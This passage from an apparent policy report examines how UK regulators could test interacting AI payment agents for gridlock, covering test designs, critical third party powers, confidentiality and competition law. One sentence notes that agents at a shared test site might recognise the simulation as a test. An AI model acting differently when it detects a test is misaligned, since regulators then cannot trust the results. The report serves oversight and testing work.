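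| Limited live trials | Real payments to and from its own agent | Prompts, tools and limits, and any unannounced updates | The other banks, the payment system's operator and probably the vendors | The first two claims, and a failure rate for ordinary days |

A bank can start with *stand-in agents* without asking anyone. It could write some that pay immediately and others that wait until they have received everything due to them, then increase the share of waiting agents until payments stop. If one design of the bank's own agent freezes when 30% of the stand-ins wait, and another freezes only at 60%, the second looks better, but the bank still doesn't know how many of its real counterparts wait.

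Aldasoro and Desai ran their experiment using *public access to vendors' models*. Their notes show the main drawback, which is that the models on offer change. By the time they published, ChatGPT's ordinary website no longer offered o3, although developers could still reach it by other means. They advised anyone repeating the work without o3 to use the latest model. Key situations gave consistent results with GPT-5, but a regulator couldn't assume that for every update. A bank's agent also includes instructions, tools and limits. If a competing bank has told its agent to keep £2bn in reserve until noon, a test that uses the right model without that instruction will give the wrong answer.

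A *sealed vendor model*, of the kind grid operators already demand from equipment manufacturers, could include the vendor's own instructions and tools. It would include a particular bank's limits only if that bank agreed to supply them. A vendor may refuse to release its most valuable model and instead let the tester send payment scenarios to it on the vendor's servers. The vendor could then see the test scenarios, and the tester would need a way to confirm that the model answering was the one customers use.

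At a *shared site*, vendors and banks would connect their agents to a simulated payment system run by the regulator. The regulator could reproduce the mix of builds in use and keep held-out agents that developers have not practised against. The agents might still recognise the simulation as a test. Apart from a live trial, this is the only route in which a bank's agent interacts with several competitors' agents with the settings they really use, but it also needs the most cooperation.

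In a *limited live trial*, the agents would send real payments under tight caps. The builds and settings would certainly be genuine, but evidence would accumulate slowly. A year of 250 business days without gridlock would support only the claim that gridlock occurs on fewer than about 1.2% of days, and supporting a rate below one day in 10,000 would take 120 such years. The caps would also interfere with the test, because an agent that has access to £1bn of cash but may send only £1m never runs short and has no reason to wait. The operator could instead give each agent a separate account holding £1m, with payments scaled to match, so that a freeze would be possible but harmless. Even that would not create a real crisis, which the operator could hardly cause on purpose.

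The regulator could rule out one kind of gridlock only by changing the payment system. Some systems already have a *liquidity-saving mechanism*, software that finds offsetting payments in a central queue and settles them together. It could settle the three £8m debts at once without reducing any bank's cash, but not if an agent never sends its payments to the queue. A rule could require banks to submit every payment by a set hour and to hold enough cash to cover the difference between what they owe and what they are due. If the banks complied and the software worked, the queued payments would settle even if the agents would otherwise have delayed them. The agents could still cause harm before that hour, or send a payment to the wrong person.

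### Could the UK compel vendors to take part?

British regulators can more easily give orders to the banks, which they already supervise, than to vendors, which are mostly outside their reach unless the Treasury designates them as *critical third parties*. Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier if it thinks that failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and the number and type of firms that use them. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee designated suppliers.

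The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Breeden replied in April that an AI provider could qualify if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The first four designations took effect on 13 July. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, lists Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

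None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Microsoft and Google sell AI models as well as cloud services, but oversight covers only the services the financial system depends on, and the July announcement does not mention AI models. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, a designation takes about six months, so one that began in December 2026 would finish around June 2027.

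Designating a supplier does not automatically lead to a test of how agents interact. Under the FCA's *Assurance, scenario testing and incident management playbook exercise* (2025), a designated supplier must regularly test whether it can keep its service running through a severe disruption. It must also rehearse its response to an incident with a representative sample of client firms, within a year of designation and at least every two years afterwards. A vendor could meet both requirements even if its agents, though available all day, were stuck waiting for one another to pay.

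The regulators do have a wider power under section 312N of the same Act, *Power of direction*. They can order a designated supplier to "do anything specified in the direction" if this seems necessary or expedient for advancing one of their objectives, which for the Bank of England include financial stability. The wording appears broad enough to cover an order to connect an agent to a shared test site by a given date. The guidance also tells suppliers to test particular scenarios when the regulators ask.

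One obstacle is that the legal test for designating a vendor concerns failure or disruption. In their joint supervisory statement on critical third parties (Bank of England, 2024), the regulators count a service as disrupted if it does not perform as intended. But an agent that cautiously holds back payments may be performing as its vendor intended, even while it helps to cause gridlock. It would be easier to justify designating the vendor on the grounds that many banks would be in trouble if its service went down. Once it was designated, the regulators could use the power of direction for any of their objectives.

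An order also binds only the company the Treasury has designated. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains that the regulators can demand information from other companies in the same group but enforce their rules against the designated one. A large technology group may develop its models in one company and sell cloud services to British banks through another.

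The regime is also meant for a small number of suppliers. If the Treasury designated four of the ten vendors, the regulators could compel tests of 12 of the 30 builds. Those 12 form 66 pairs, only 15% of all possible pairs. Each of the other vendors might be too small to threaten the financial system on its own, but their agents could still contribute to gridlock.

Regulators could reach the remaining vendors through their customers, by forbidding banks to use a payment agent unless its vendor agrees to take part in joint tests. This would not require any designation. Vendors that value the British market would probably agree, since refusing would mean losing every large bank at once. A vendor with little British business might leave instead, and banks would then depend more heavily on the vendors that stayed.

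A vendor could face similar demands elsewhere. On 2 December 2026, EU regulators signalled that oversight under the Digital Operational Resilience Act could eventually extend from cloud providers to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). If each authority set up its own site, a vendor would have to connect the same builds to each one.

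### Confidentiality and competition law

A regulator's power to order a test does not determine who may see the results. Vendors will want to keep their instructions and tools confidential, and banks will want to do the same with their limits and reserves. The payment data may identify customers, so the tester should use invented payments or remove the customers' details.

The Bank of England and the other British regulators require designated suppliers to give client firms the results of mandatory tests, with protection for confidential information. They also expect suppliers to ensure that non-disclosure agreements do not stop them from sharing the results of industry-wide tests with regulators. Neither provision was written with competing AI agents in mind. If two vendors' agents gridlock, neither vendor can fully explain the result to its clients without revealing how the other's agent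 behaved.

The regulators are more protective of the technology itself. When a supplier stops providing a service, they do not expect it to hand its intellectual property to clients or competitors beyond what is needed to end the service in an orderly way. That guidance does not cover joint tests, but it suggests that regulators could more easily order a vendor to run its agent at a shared site than to give every bank a copy.

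Competition law is a further reason for the regulator to run the test. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, and sharing commercially sensitive information can count as such an agreement. The ten vendors would take a legal risk if they met to compare how their agents respond to one another, even if they only wanted to prevent gridlock. The Act exempts an agreement to the extent that the parties make it to comply with a legal requirement. A precise order from the regulator would protect the vendors better than an invitation to cooperate, but only for the exchanges that the order required.

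Banks could also misuse what they learned. If a bank discovers that a competitor's agent always pays by 10:00, it can set its own agent to wait until 10:05 and pay with the incoming money. If every bank does the same, nobody pays by 10:00, and the test has helped to cause the gridlock it was meant to prevent.

The regulator could give each bank its own results and a combined figure for the others, much as the Bank of England published only combined results from its system-wide exercise. But if only two vendors take part in a test, each can subtract its own delays from the total and learn the other's. The regulator would therefore need to combine results from several vendors before releasing them. It would also need to tell a vendor privately if its agent stopped making payments.
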